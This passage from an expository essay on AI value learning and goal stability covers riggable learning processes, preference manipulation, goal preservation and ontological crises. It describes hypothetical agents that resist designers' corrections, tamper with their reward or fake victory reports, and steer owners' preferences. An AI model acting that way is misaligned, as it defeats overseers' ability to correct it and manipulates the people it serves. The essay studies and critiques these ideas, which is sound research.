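An agent can exploit a learning process even when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that color. Before the flip, the program can choose to reverse its goal, so that it aims to lose, but it can't change its color. The probability that its goal will be a win for white is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The program will still choose to reverse its goal, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

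Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behavior, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the second process may involve very strange goals. In the middle case of the career example, write $B$ for the banker's utility function and $D$ for the doctor's. The equivalent process gives the child the goal $1.5B - 0.5D$ if both parents would say banking, and $0.5B + 0.5D$ if they would disagree. After the mother says banking, the two cases are equally probable, and the average is the banker's utility function:

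$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5B - 0.5D) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5B + 0.5D) = B$$

The chess program also has an equivalent of this kind, which likewise reverses the program's goal. Unriggable learning is therefore not enough for a designer who wants the program to win at chess.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid to see what they would do with such processes. Collecting money was worth 10 if the goal was banking, collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 if the goal was medicine, and each step cost 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as the correct one. When the mother was certain to say banking and the father medicine, the agent walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. It could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money, but its goal became banking only if she said so.

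When both parents were certain to say medicine, the agent avoided them and took the money. Until it asked, its goal was an equal mixture of the two possible goals, so it earned 4.9 by that goal but −0.1 by the correct one. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, while an agent that relied on the mother's answer averaged 5.0.

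A riggable learner may even do something that is worse for every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's payoff by 1 whichever career is right. If she is certain to say banking, the child still asks her and gets $10 - 1 = 9$, because asking the father would lead to medicine and a payoff of 1. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a more encouraging result: under broad conditions, when agents are uncertain about their own values, pausing to refine them has positive expected utility. The agent that avoided its parents shows why the theorem needs conditions. By its own reckoning, it would have earned only 0.7 if it had asked the father and then fetched the stethoscope, compared with 4.9 for not asking.

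None of these agents refutes the revision reading. If the robot's goal is the taste its owner already has, it learns about her and its final goal stays the same. If its goal is whatever she says, its working goal can really change from one drink to the other, but the robot can choose the result, so the change isn't a response to evidence that tea is better worth wanting. (A robot that judged the future only by its present working goal would have the opposite motive, to prevent any change.)

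### Tastes that form when someone asks

The rule that removes the motive for steering assumes that the owner already prefers tea or coffee, but she may not have a preference until the robot asks. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. In one well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". In the user study reported in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants describing the feed they wanted often adopted the system's suggestions or reacted against them.

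Suppose that when the robot asks "Tea?", the owner chooses tea on eight mornings out of ten, but when it asks "Coffee?", she chooses tea on only four. If she had no preference before the question, the robot's 0.6 isn't the probability of any fact about her, and the robot has no neutral question to ask.

One reply is that this happens mainly when people don't care much. In the research Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes a person's preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. A woman who hates coffee will not start to like it because a robot offers her some, and someone who hardly cares which drink she gets isn't harmed much if the robot influences her answer. This reply is good for a single cup of tea but weaker for a system that talks to someone every day for years, because small changes can add up. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather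 Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such systems might gradually move people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

Another reply is to define the goal by what would have happened without the machine's influence. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. A machine told to maximize whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write its own. But if the goal is whatever someone *would* have written had the machine never been turned on, the machine gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its message is no evidence of what that person would have written.

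*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this counterfactual method and a more direct one, in which the machine treats what the user tells it as evidence about the goal the user intended. Unlike the direct method, the counterfactual method doesn't require the user to have an intention already, because even a user with no settled taste would have given some answer to a standard question.

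But the designers have to choose the standard question, and their choice partly determines the goal. In the grid experiments, the mother's answer was correct only because Armstrong and colleagues had chosen going to the mother as the default. The method can also give the wrong result when someone changes for good reasons. Suppose the owner tries a better coffee at the robot's suggestion and comes to love it. A robot that serves the taste she would have had without the suggestion would keep bringing her tea.

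Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify a learning process while the machine is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable machine must therefore settle in advance what counts as evidence about its goal, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they get this wrong, they can correct the machine later only by changing the rule that was supposed to stay fixed.

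### Learning from someone who changes

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed, $\theta$ is fixed, but more recent work allows it to change. The robot can handle such changes fairly easily if it finds out how its owner liked each drink. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a person whose preference switches at most $K$ times, without warning. The number of mistakes is proportional to the length of the interaction if the learner ignores feedback on its actions, but to $K$ if it updates after its first mistake following each switch.

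Suppose the owner switches permanently from tea to coffee on one of the next hundred mornings, each equally likely. Without feedback, the robot's best plan is to make tea for about the first fifty mornings and coffee after that, which will be wrong on 25 mornings on average. If the robot can tell from her face that she got the wrong drink, it will be wrong once.

Preferences can also drift gradually. *PREFER* (2026), which concerns a system that summarizes reviews for individual users, gives a limit on the learner's losses that grows with the total change in the user's preferences. This guarantee covers the quality of the results, but it doesn't establish that the system's estimates come close to what the user prefers.

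*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game between a person and an assistant, in which the person may want something different in every round. Only she knows what she wants. The assistant sees her actions, and the two have to develop a way of communicating as they play. The paper's algorithms achieve about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have achieved, apart from a shortfall that shrinks toward zero per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

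The guarantee holds only if the sequence of wants is settled before the first round, so that it can't depend on what the robot does. Without that restriction, the robot may do badly forever. Suppose there are three drinks and the owner can give only two signals. Over 300 mornings, there must be some drink that she wants on at most 100. With hindsight, she and the robot could have used one signal for each of the other two drinks and been right on at least 200 mornings. But while they are still learning, each morning there is some drink that the robot has at most an even chance of getting right. If she always wants whichever drink that is, they can expect to be right on at most 150 mornings.

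This shows that no guarantee can cover every way people's tastes might respond to a machine. The restriction that makes the 63% guarantee possible also excludes an owner who forms her taste when the robot asks. A robot may still succeed with real people, since an owner doesn't pick her tastes to defeat it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person's preferences as part of the state of the world, so the machine's actions can change them, and the person may judge the same action differently before and after the change. Suppose a robot persuades its owner to switch from coffee to tea, and then makes tea for a year. That year is bad by her old taste and good by her new one, and more evidence about her tastes won't settle which one should count.

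Existing methods favor either people's earlier preferences or their later ones, though no one has decided which they should favor. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary of the results, a machine that learns by imitating people favors the preferences they had early on, while one that learns from their ratings favors the preferences they have after interacting with it. Learning from ratings can therefore give the machine an incentive to change people's preferences.

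One cautious rule allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants tea or coffee, and an unwanted drink is slightly worse than none because the owner has to pour it away. The robot then makes nothing, because either drink might be unwanted. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend doing nothing in many real situations.

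They would let machines influence people within limits. In their model, the world $x$, the person's preferences $\theta$ and her beliefs $b$ all change together, depending on the machine's action $a$ and on $m$, the way it presents her options:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The machine aims at her well-being over the whole period, which it can only estimate. So even here, the final goal stays fixed while her preferences change. Among other limits, the machine must not create too much conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, and she must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back.

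The second limit uses the owner's preferences at the end, which the machine may have shaped. If the robot had talked her into liking tea, she would look back on her year of tea with complete satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want a limit on manipulation. It would have to distinguish the robot's remark about stale coffee from its suggestion that she try a better coffee, although both would change her taste.

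## An agent that is offered a different goal

A woman whose robot has talked her into liking tea may be glad of the change, because she judges it by her new taste. But an agent that foresees such a change can judge it only by its current values. According to a well-known argument, a rational agent will therefore keep its final goal even when it could easily swap it for another.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008. As Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) summarize it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self works toward the same goal, so it will want its future self to do that. Omohundro called this a basic drive of intelligent systems. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble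 for their other plans, without having a drive to do it. He thinks an agent would protect its final goal for the same kind of reason, so wanting to keep that goal is an instrumental value. The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an agent will routinely change as it learns.

Bostrom considers keeping the same goal a more fundamental value than survival, at least for software that can copy itself. A program might let someone delete it in favor of a faster program with the same goal, but resist being kept running with a different one.

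In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Telling him how much he would enjoy killing afterwards wouldn't change his mind.

### A hundred paperclips or a thousand staples

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and will make 100 of them if nobody interferes. It can press a button that would make it want only staples. Staples are easier to make, so it would then make 1,000 staples and no paperclips.

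If the machine scores both futures by its present utility function, keeping the goal scores 100 and changing it scores 0. If it scores each future by the function it would have in that future, keeping the goal still scores 100, but changing it scores 1,000. This second comparison assumes that a staple under one function is worth as much as a paperclip under the other, which nothing in the example requires. The argument for keeping the goal therefore depends on which function the machine uses to score the futures and on whether it foresees what the button will do.

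Everitt and colleagues study agents that differ in these two respects. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any change at any time. Applied to the button, their three kinds of agent reason as follows:

| Agent | What it expects if it presses the button | Which function scores the result | Keep the goal | Press the button |
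|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1,000 staples | The present one | 100 | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 paperclips | The present one | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonistic | 1,000 staples | The later one | 100 | 1,000 |

The ignorant agent overlooks that changing its goal would change its later actions. It's like a man who thinks a drug would destroy his love for his children but expects to go on looking after them exactly as before. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident, with arbitrarily bad results. They expect agents like this to be built by designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world.

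The hedonistic agent can do even better than staples. Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, and the proof shows that the agent's best choice is a function that gives 1 to everything. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, its total utility is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, the highest possible total. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program whose utility is the reward it receives for winning. The program finds a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then has no reason to play well, and may care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back.

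The realistic agent wouldn't use the bug, because it would expect to win fewer games afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the *original* utility function, in every situation it reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as its choices remain just as good. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of the ignorant agent.

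The theorem protects the goal as written, which may not be what the designers intended. The realistic chess program could still tamper with the chessboard software to report victories that never happened, because its utility function scores the reward it receives and false reports would bring that reward.

The theorem also doesn't show that every rational agent must be realistic, since the designers choose the scoring function. But a hedonistic machine would give up paperclips for anything that scored higher, so it never wanted them for their own sake. Its terminal value was a high score, and it still has that after pressing the button. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake and understands the button has good reason not to press it.

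In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires even this. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to pursue a goal it has. Once the machine has stopped wanting paperclips, it doesn't fail by making none. This is convincing when a goal fades, since a man who loses interest in chess has done nothing irrational. It is less convincing about the button, because the machine still wants paperclips when it decides to press it, and so chooses a future with none over a future with 100.

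### When changing the goal serves the goal

If keeping a goal is only an instrumental value, something else may outweigh it. Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

One case involves trust. Suppose the machine has enough wire for 100 paperclips, and a supplier offers it enough for 300 more if it later returns enough for 100. A machine whose only final goal is making paperclips would keep all the wire, so a supplier who can read its goals will refuse to deal with it. But if the machine first adds keeping its promises as a second final goal, and lets the supplier check, it will end up with 100 + 300 − 100 = 300 paperclips instead of 100, so by its present utility function it should make the change.

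Other agents may also care what goals an agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them. Or it may have a final goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become motivated by compassion. In the last case, storing part of a goal takes up memory that has a better use. Suppose one clause of a machine's utility function covers a situation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising, and having the clause would then save it 10 paperclips. The clause is worth 0.01 paperclips on average. If the memory it occupies could help to make one more paperclip, the machine should delete the clause.

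Bostrom adds a stranger case in a footnote. An agent might treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will decide, and adopt a goal of helping them because that would suggest they had adopted a goal of helping it. He points out that the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

These exceptions don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem's assumptions exclude the most important exceptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, which rules out cases where a supplier reads the agent's goals. They also assume that the agent's utility function ignores such modifications, which rules out a wish to be compassionate.

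The exceptions give an agent a reason to change a terminal value, but only the kind of reason Kate had for becoming devoted to surgery. The supplier's offer makes it useful to care about promises, but it isn't evidence that promises are worth keeping for their own sake.

People seem much less protective of their goals than these machines. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are. But some changes are deliberate, such as those that come with having a child. Bostrom thinks that someone who doesn't particularly like children may still want to become a person who cares about somebody for their own sake, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent. Coming to value the child is part of getting either one.

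### Changes the agent doesn't choose

The paperclip machine refuses to press the button, but its goal could still change in ways it didn't choose. A fault could corrupt its memory, or a programmer could edit its utility function while it was switched off. Everitt and colleagues set aside changes made by others, but they mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. This could happen even while the rover was trying its best to pursue its goal.

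Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, argues that such errors are always possible, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent that avoids every action it believes would change its utility function might still choose one that does. She also notes that a machine with limited time may settle for the first action that seems good enough, so it won't always find the one that best protects its goal.

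An agent may even take this risk knowingly. Suppose an upgrade would raise the machine's output from 100 paperclips to 120 but has a 1% chance of scrambling its goal so that it makes none. The expected output with the upgrade is $0.99 \times 120 = 118.8$ paperclips, so the machine should accept it. If it keeps getting offers that each raise its output by a fifth at the same risk, it should accept every one. After a hundred upgrades, the chance that its original goal is intact is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A realistic agent that never makes a mistake about probabilities can therefore expect to lose its goal eventually.

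The argument does predict that an agent will resist changes it can foresee and prevent. If its designers realize that they should have asked for staples, the machine will score their correction at 0 and would sacrifice up to 99 of its 100 paperclips to stop them. Everitt and colleagues count this as a serious drawback of realistic agents. (Whether trained language models behave this way is a matter for experiment.)

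This also matters for machines that are supposed to learn their goals. Suppose a household robot's utility function currently favors tea, and its program will replace that function if the owner says "coffee". A realistic robot would prefer not to hear her answer and would modify itself to stop learning. Dewey's design avoids this because the function that scores the future includes the rule for learning.

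### Does a paperclip need paper?

A machine might also change its goal by thinking about it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that defenders of goal preservation wrongly treat what an agent wants as entirely separate from what it believes about the world. He thinks some people change their ultimate goals because they have come to see the world differently, and that an intelligent machine could too. Defenders can reply that people who change their ultimate goals never had a single final goal, because evolution left human minds disorganized. Totschnig grants that this is probably true of some of these people, but not of all.

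Part of his case is about what a goal means. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something shaped like a paperclip is still a paperclip when the machine has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, to make more of them. A machine that decided it wasn't would have a reason to leave the paper and the people alone. Petersen suggested that a technical description of the alloy, shape and size might avoid the question. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can change. The official definition of a meter, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. (A term might even turn out to refer to nothing at all, which raises problems of its own.)

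If the original goal already implied that paperclips must be usable, the machine has only learned what its goal covers, as the household robot did when it learned that serving its owner meant making coffee. If the goal left the question open, the machine adds something to it, like the woman who decided after selling her car that honesty required more than avoiding false statements. The argument for goal preservation can't rule this out, because the machine can't reject an interpretation for producing too few paperclips until it has decided what counts as a paperclip.

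But not every machine would need to interpret its goal. A program might count any object that passes a fixed test with a scale and a camera. It could keep making these objects even after learning that people would no longer call them paperclips, because its utility function refers to the test, not the word. Like Totschnig, Dennis finds it hard to imagine such a rigid superintelligence, but she doesn't think this proves that one couldn't exist.

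Totschnig's other argument is about whether the goal is valid. He says an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand goals, and would know that a goal has force only because of some value it serves. It would look for the value behind making paperclips, find none, and give up the goal. He claims that "we can be sure" such an AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. He concludes that we needn't fear a machine that turns the world into paperclips, but also that we can't hope to control a superintelligence by choosing its goal well.

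This goes too far. If the machine wants paperclips only because they serve some further value, that value is its final goal and paperclips were always a means. Dennis makes a similar point about a machine that makes paperclips as long as this serves humanity and then turns to something more useful. The goal at the top of such a hierarchy is still a final goal, although she doubts that this makes the machine any less autonomous.

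Totschnig could answer that the machine discovers the higher value by coming to understand the world, without having wanted it before. But understanding a value doesn't always make someone adopt it. An anthropologist may know exactly what a code of honor demands, and why its followers think it binding, without wanting to fight a duel. Similarly, a machine could understand that people expect goals to have a justification without sharing that expectation. Bostrom goes further, arguing that even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. Totschnig describes how a machine might revise its final goal, but he doesn't show that every intelligent machine would.

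### Pills and arguments

Gandhi refuses the pill, but he might listen to an argument. Yudkowsky thinks moral arguments can change people's terminal values, and even change what they accept as a moral argument. In his writings on what "right" means, he adds that all of this develops from a particular starting point, which includes both what a person values now, such as people's happiness and their control over their own lives, and which arguments would sway him if he heard them. His present values then approximate the values he would have after hearing every argument, so far as there is a definite answer to what those would be.

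On this view, a person can be wrong about what is right, because deciding something doesn't make it right. If it did, Gandhi could take the pill, decide to kill, and be right to kill. He would be like the robot that could make tea the right drink by influencing its owner's answer.

Suppose a man cares about the suffering of his countrymen but not of foreigners. A friend points out that a burn hurts a foreigner just as much, and after thinking about it he comes to want foreigners not to suffer, for their own sake. A realistic agent that assigned utility only to its countrymen's welfare would have avoided the conversation if it had foreseen this change, because it would expect to do less for them afterwards. Most people wouldn't avoid it, or would be a little ashamed if they did. This suggests that they don't have a complete utility function of that kind. Yudkowsky says that he isn't a consistent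 maximizer of expected utility, so the theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to him.

But the fact that the man's new concern grew out of his starting point doesn't distinguish an argument from a pill, because his brain was also disposed to respond to pills before he took any. An argument differs from a pill only if it gives him something he recognizes as a reason, and a clever demagogue can offer him that too. The order in which he hears arguments may also matter. Perhaps an argument for putting his own country first would have convinced him if he had heard it a year earlier, and made him unwilling to consider his friend's. Then there are two answers to what he would value after hearing every argument, just as there were two right careers for the child whose parents disagreed.

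When the answer doesn't depend on the order, Yudkowsky's view counts against the revision reading. The man had reasons to change his terminal values. His tendency to find certain arguments convincing stayed the same, and that tendency isn't something he wants.

### A machine with only instrumental goals

Wentworth and Lorell question whether a machine needs a terminal goal. Their 2025 post *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* describes a man who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But he does mind if the oven melts or the eggs break while he is out buying cocoa powder, because he still needs them. His instrumental goal of getting cocoa comes with limits that his terminal goal lacks.

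A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of his restaurant has to respect many more limits. He doesn't know what the next customers will order, and other chefs need to be able to find the eggs. Suppose there are twelve eggs left. A cake made with all twelve is worth 1.1, and a cake made with four is worth 1. The other eight would be enough for two more dishes worth 1 each, and each dish has an even chance of being ordered.

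$$\text{use twelve: } 1.1 \qquad\qquad \text{use four: } 1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$$

He uses four, whereas a chef who wanted only the cake would use all twelve. For the same reason, he keeps plates clean and counters clear for his colleagues. Bostrom argues that agents with almost any final goal will try to acquire resources. Wentworth and Lorell reply that an agent pursuing an instrumental goal has reason to leave widely useful resources available to others who share its final goal.

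Wentworth and Lorell then propose a machine whose goals are all instrumental, with no terminal goal at the top. It would avoid interfering with what almost everyone's plans require, and they hope it would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it. One attraction is that agents readily give up instrumental goals, as the chef does when he stops baking because the customer has cancelled the order. They present this as a direction for research and say they have yet to work out exactly what such goals are.

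But the chef's restraint comes from wanting the restaurant to succeed. As they admit, he might be happy to inconvenience a taxi driver in another city. If nothing mattered to the machine for its own sake, it would have no more reason to protect the eggs than to break them, like the man who wanted health, work and money only for the sake of one another. It must therefore have at least one terminal value, perhaps that it not get in the way of other agents' plans. That may be a much safer terminal value than paperclips, but the machine would have the usual reason to protect it. The machine would let people change this value only if their plan to do so was among the plans it tried not to obstruct.

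Plans also conflict. A head chef who closes the restaurant for a month to enlarge the kitchen stops his colleagues from cooking, but he may be right to do so if the restaurant will do better afterwards. A machine that only tried to keep out of everyone's way would have no goal like the restaurant's success to help it choose between an owner who wanted a new kitchen and customers who wanted dinner.

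## An agent whose goal refers to something that does not exist

An agent can't avoid learning as easily as it can refuse a pill or leave a button alone. Its utility function scores outcomes as its world model describes them. When the agent replaces that model with a more accurate one, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain.

Wanting something that doesn't exist isn't a problem in itself. A reader's comment on Ngo's post *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* describes a boy who looks forward to a cake all the way home, then learns that his mother was too busy to bake it. His belief changes, but he still wants cake, and he can still rank an evening with cake above one without.

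The robot in Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), which collects loose change around its owner's house, is worse off. Its world model consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function has no rule for scoring the list of particles it now receives, so the robot crashes. The new model is purely factual and gives the robot no reason to think that coins aren't worth collecting, but the robot's goal no longer means anything.

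### Four places become five

The phrase "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which uses "ontology" to mean a world model. One way to avoid such a crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, not about the signal. He tries to translate the goal instead.

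His world models have a limited number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. The old and new models have the same actions and observations but different hidden states.

The old utility function $U$ scores only the old states. To score the new ones, the agent needs a map $\phi$ that matches each new state $n$ with a probability distribution over the old states $o$. The new state's utility is then a weighted average:

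$$U_{\text{new}}(n) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid n)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a robot wants to be in lit rooms, and its old model allows a room to be only dark, worth 0, or lit, worth 1. It then learns that rooms can also be dim:

| New state | Weight on "dark" | Weight on "lit" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot may be certain that a room is dim. The weights of 0.5 measure how closely a dim room resembles each of the old states, not the robot's uncertainty about the light.

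De Blanc chooses the map by how well each model can stand in for the other. He adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, that goes from old states to new ones. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. If $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new models' probabilities for moving between states after action $x$, the error is

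$$D_{KL}\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is 0 when they are the same. De Blanc adds up these errors for every action and for the observations, in both directions, and looks for the two maps with the smallest total. The total doesn't depend on what the states are called, so if the two models differ only in the names of their states, the best map matches each state with its counterpart.

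De Blanc tested the method on a robot that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see when it has reached an end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the old and new corridors and improved them in small steps. It found several maps that no small step could improve, and he kept the best from ten runs. That map matched the ends with the ends, and the new middle place about equally with the two old middle places. The right end is therefore still worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0. If the robot had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the new second place would have been worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

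De Blanc mentions another answer, that the robot should stand one step short of the right end, but he considers it a stretch. That place is fourth from the left, as the right end was in the old corridor, so the robot's old goal doesn't distinguish between "the end" and "the fourth place".

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors and that both models divide time into equal steps. He would like to avoid separating doubt about which model is right from doubt about which state the world is in, perhaps by giving utilities to some states of a single model and letting the agent generalize to the rest.

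The method also makes the more basic assumption that the best map for prediction is also the best map for value. Suppose one robot wants at least some light and another wants full light. In the old model, where a room is either dark or lit, both robots assign 0 to a dark room and 1 to a lit one. A dim room should be worth 1 to the first robot and 0 to the second, but the method assigns it 0.5 for both.

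### Diamonds without carbon

*Ontology identification problem*, from the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a machine whose goal seems precise. It should make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose its designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the machine's world model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects.

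The machine then discovers protons and neutrons. If its new model contains no type-6 objects, every outcome in it has utility 0. Say the machine is 99.9% sure of the new model but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that atoms are basic after all. One action would make 1,000 diamonds if atoms are basic, and another would make none:

$$EU(\text{first}) = 0.001 \times 1000 + 0.999 \times 0 = 1 \qquad\qquad EU(\text{second}) = 0$$

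The agent takes the first action for the sake of a universe it is almost certain it doesn't live in. In Arbital's version, the machine can't consider a universe that isn't built from basic atoms. It concludes that an enormous computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera, and it tries to make diamonds outside the simulation.

The common-sense repair is to count nuclei with six protons instead of type-6 objects. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats it as an open problem. The repair doesn't settle whether carbon-14 should count, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The old goal included carbon-14 only because the old model didn't distinguish it from ordinary carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we know that minds have parts, we can list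 which parts a chimpanzee has, but that doesn't settle how much to care about chimpanzees.

The machine could ask its programmers, unless its goal also defines a programmer as something made of type-6 objects. One commenter on the page thinks the problem arises only because the goal was written by hand in terms of a single model. A machine that had learned from its observations what a diamond is could use the same method to find diamonds in its new model. This is a good reply for ordinary diamonds, but if all the machine's examples were of ordinary carbon, it couldn't learn from them whether to count carbon-14.

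### Why temperature survives

De Blanc imagines a machine that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that some concepts are guaranteed to carry over from one model of the world to another, which would help this machine.

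Take two well-separated pieces of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Someone could work out the temperature from either piece alone, and once they know it, the details of one piece tell them nothing more about the other. Suppose a different model makes the same predictions about the two pieces and explains everything they have in common by some quantity $Q$. Since the temperature can be worked out from either piece, it is among the things they have in common, so anyone who knows $Q$ can work it out too.

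Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only concepts with these two properties have this guarantee. The other model's $Q$ could be the complete state of one piece, so a concept that can't be recovered from that piece alone might be lost. If the properties hold only approximately, so do the results. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the results "a first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express.

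However, many concepts lack the two properties, and the theorem is about what a new model can express, not what an agent should want. The theorem could show that the diamond machine's new model still distinguishes carbon from iron, but not whether the machine should count carbon-14.

### People made of particles

Dai thinks that people face the same problem as his robot. In everyday life, we divide the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter, and we treat a person's pain like a label attached to that person. Physics contains no such labels. Yet people who learn physics continue to function, and one of Dai's readers said he has no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms.

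Dai's explanation is that we keep our everyday world model, with its values, and consult physics when we need a better prediction, instead of replacing the model. He calls this "rather clever" because it means we never have to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain. But he doubts that it would work in a future where people had many copies of themselves. Today, a selfish man only has to favor whatever his model labels "me". If he had a thousand copies, he would have to decide whether to care about all of them or only about one, and his old selfishness wouldn't settle the question.

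The usual human example is loss of faith, which LessWrong's *ontological crisis* describes as making a believer's goals obsolete or even nonsensical. Dai disagrees, saying that the believer's model hardly changes, since a world of people and matter is a world of gods, people and matter in which the number of gods is zero. One of his readers thought that losing God would be harder than learning about atoms, because a coin still exists once we learn that it is made of particles, while God, if the believer was wrong, never existed.

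Dai is right that the model barely changes, but the believer's values can still change a lot. The boy's dinner is worth as much to him without the cake, but if someone thinks that things are good only because God wants them, everything else loses its value for them when they stop believing in God.

Suppose a woman with this belief has spent her life caring for the sick. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes three things such a person might do. She might conclude that nothing is good any more. She might look for the closest thing to God and follow that. Or she might go back to what she felt before she had a theory of goodness, such as pity for people in pain, and start again from there. Each position is stable, because someone who fully adopted it would not want to leave it, so she can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent.

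Arbital prefers the third because her theory depended on a factual mistake. But it points out that some of our best ideas may have developed from such mistakes. For example, the belief that God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who discarded everything built on that belief might not rediscover equal rights from pity alone.

### The old value or a new one?

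The case for saying that a value survives translation is strongest when nothing practical changes. In *Rescuing the utility function*, a man values warmth for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The warmth of warm water consists of that motion, so he has what he wanted rather than a substitute, and he need not conclude that warmth was an illusion. He still ranks a warm summer above a cold winter, and it would be odd to say that he now has a different terminal value.

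But suppose he had always counted hot chili peppers as warm too. Physics now separates them from fires. Say that he valued a warm thing at 1 before he knew which kind it was, and that each kind was equally likely. If the old value should be the average of the new ones, as in Jeffrey's decision theory, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{fire}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{chili}} = 1$$

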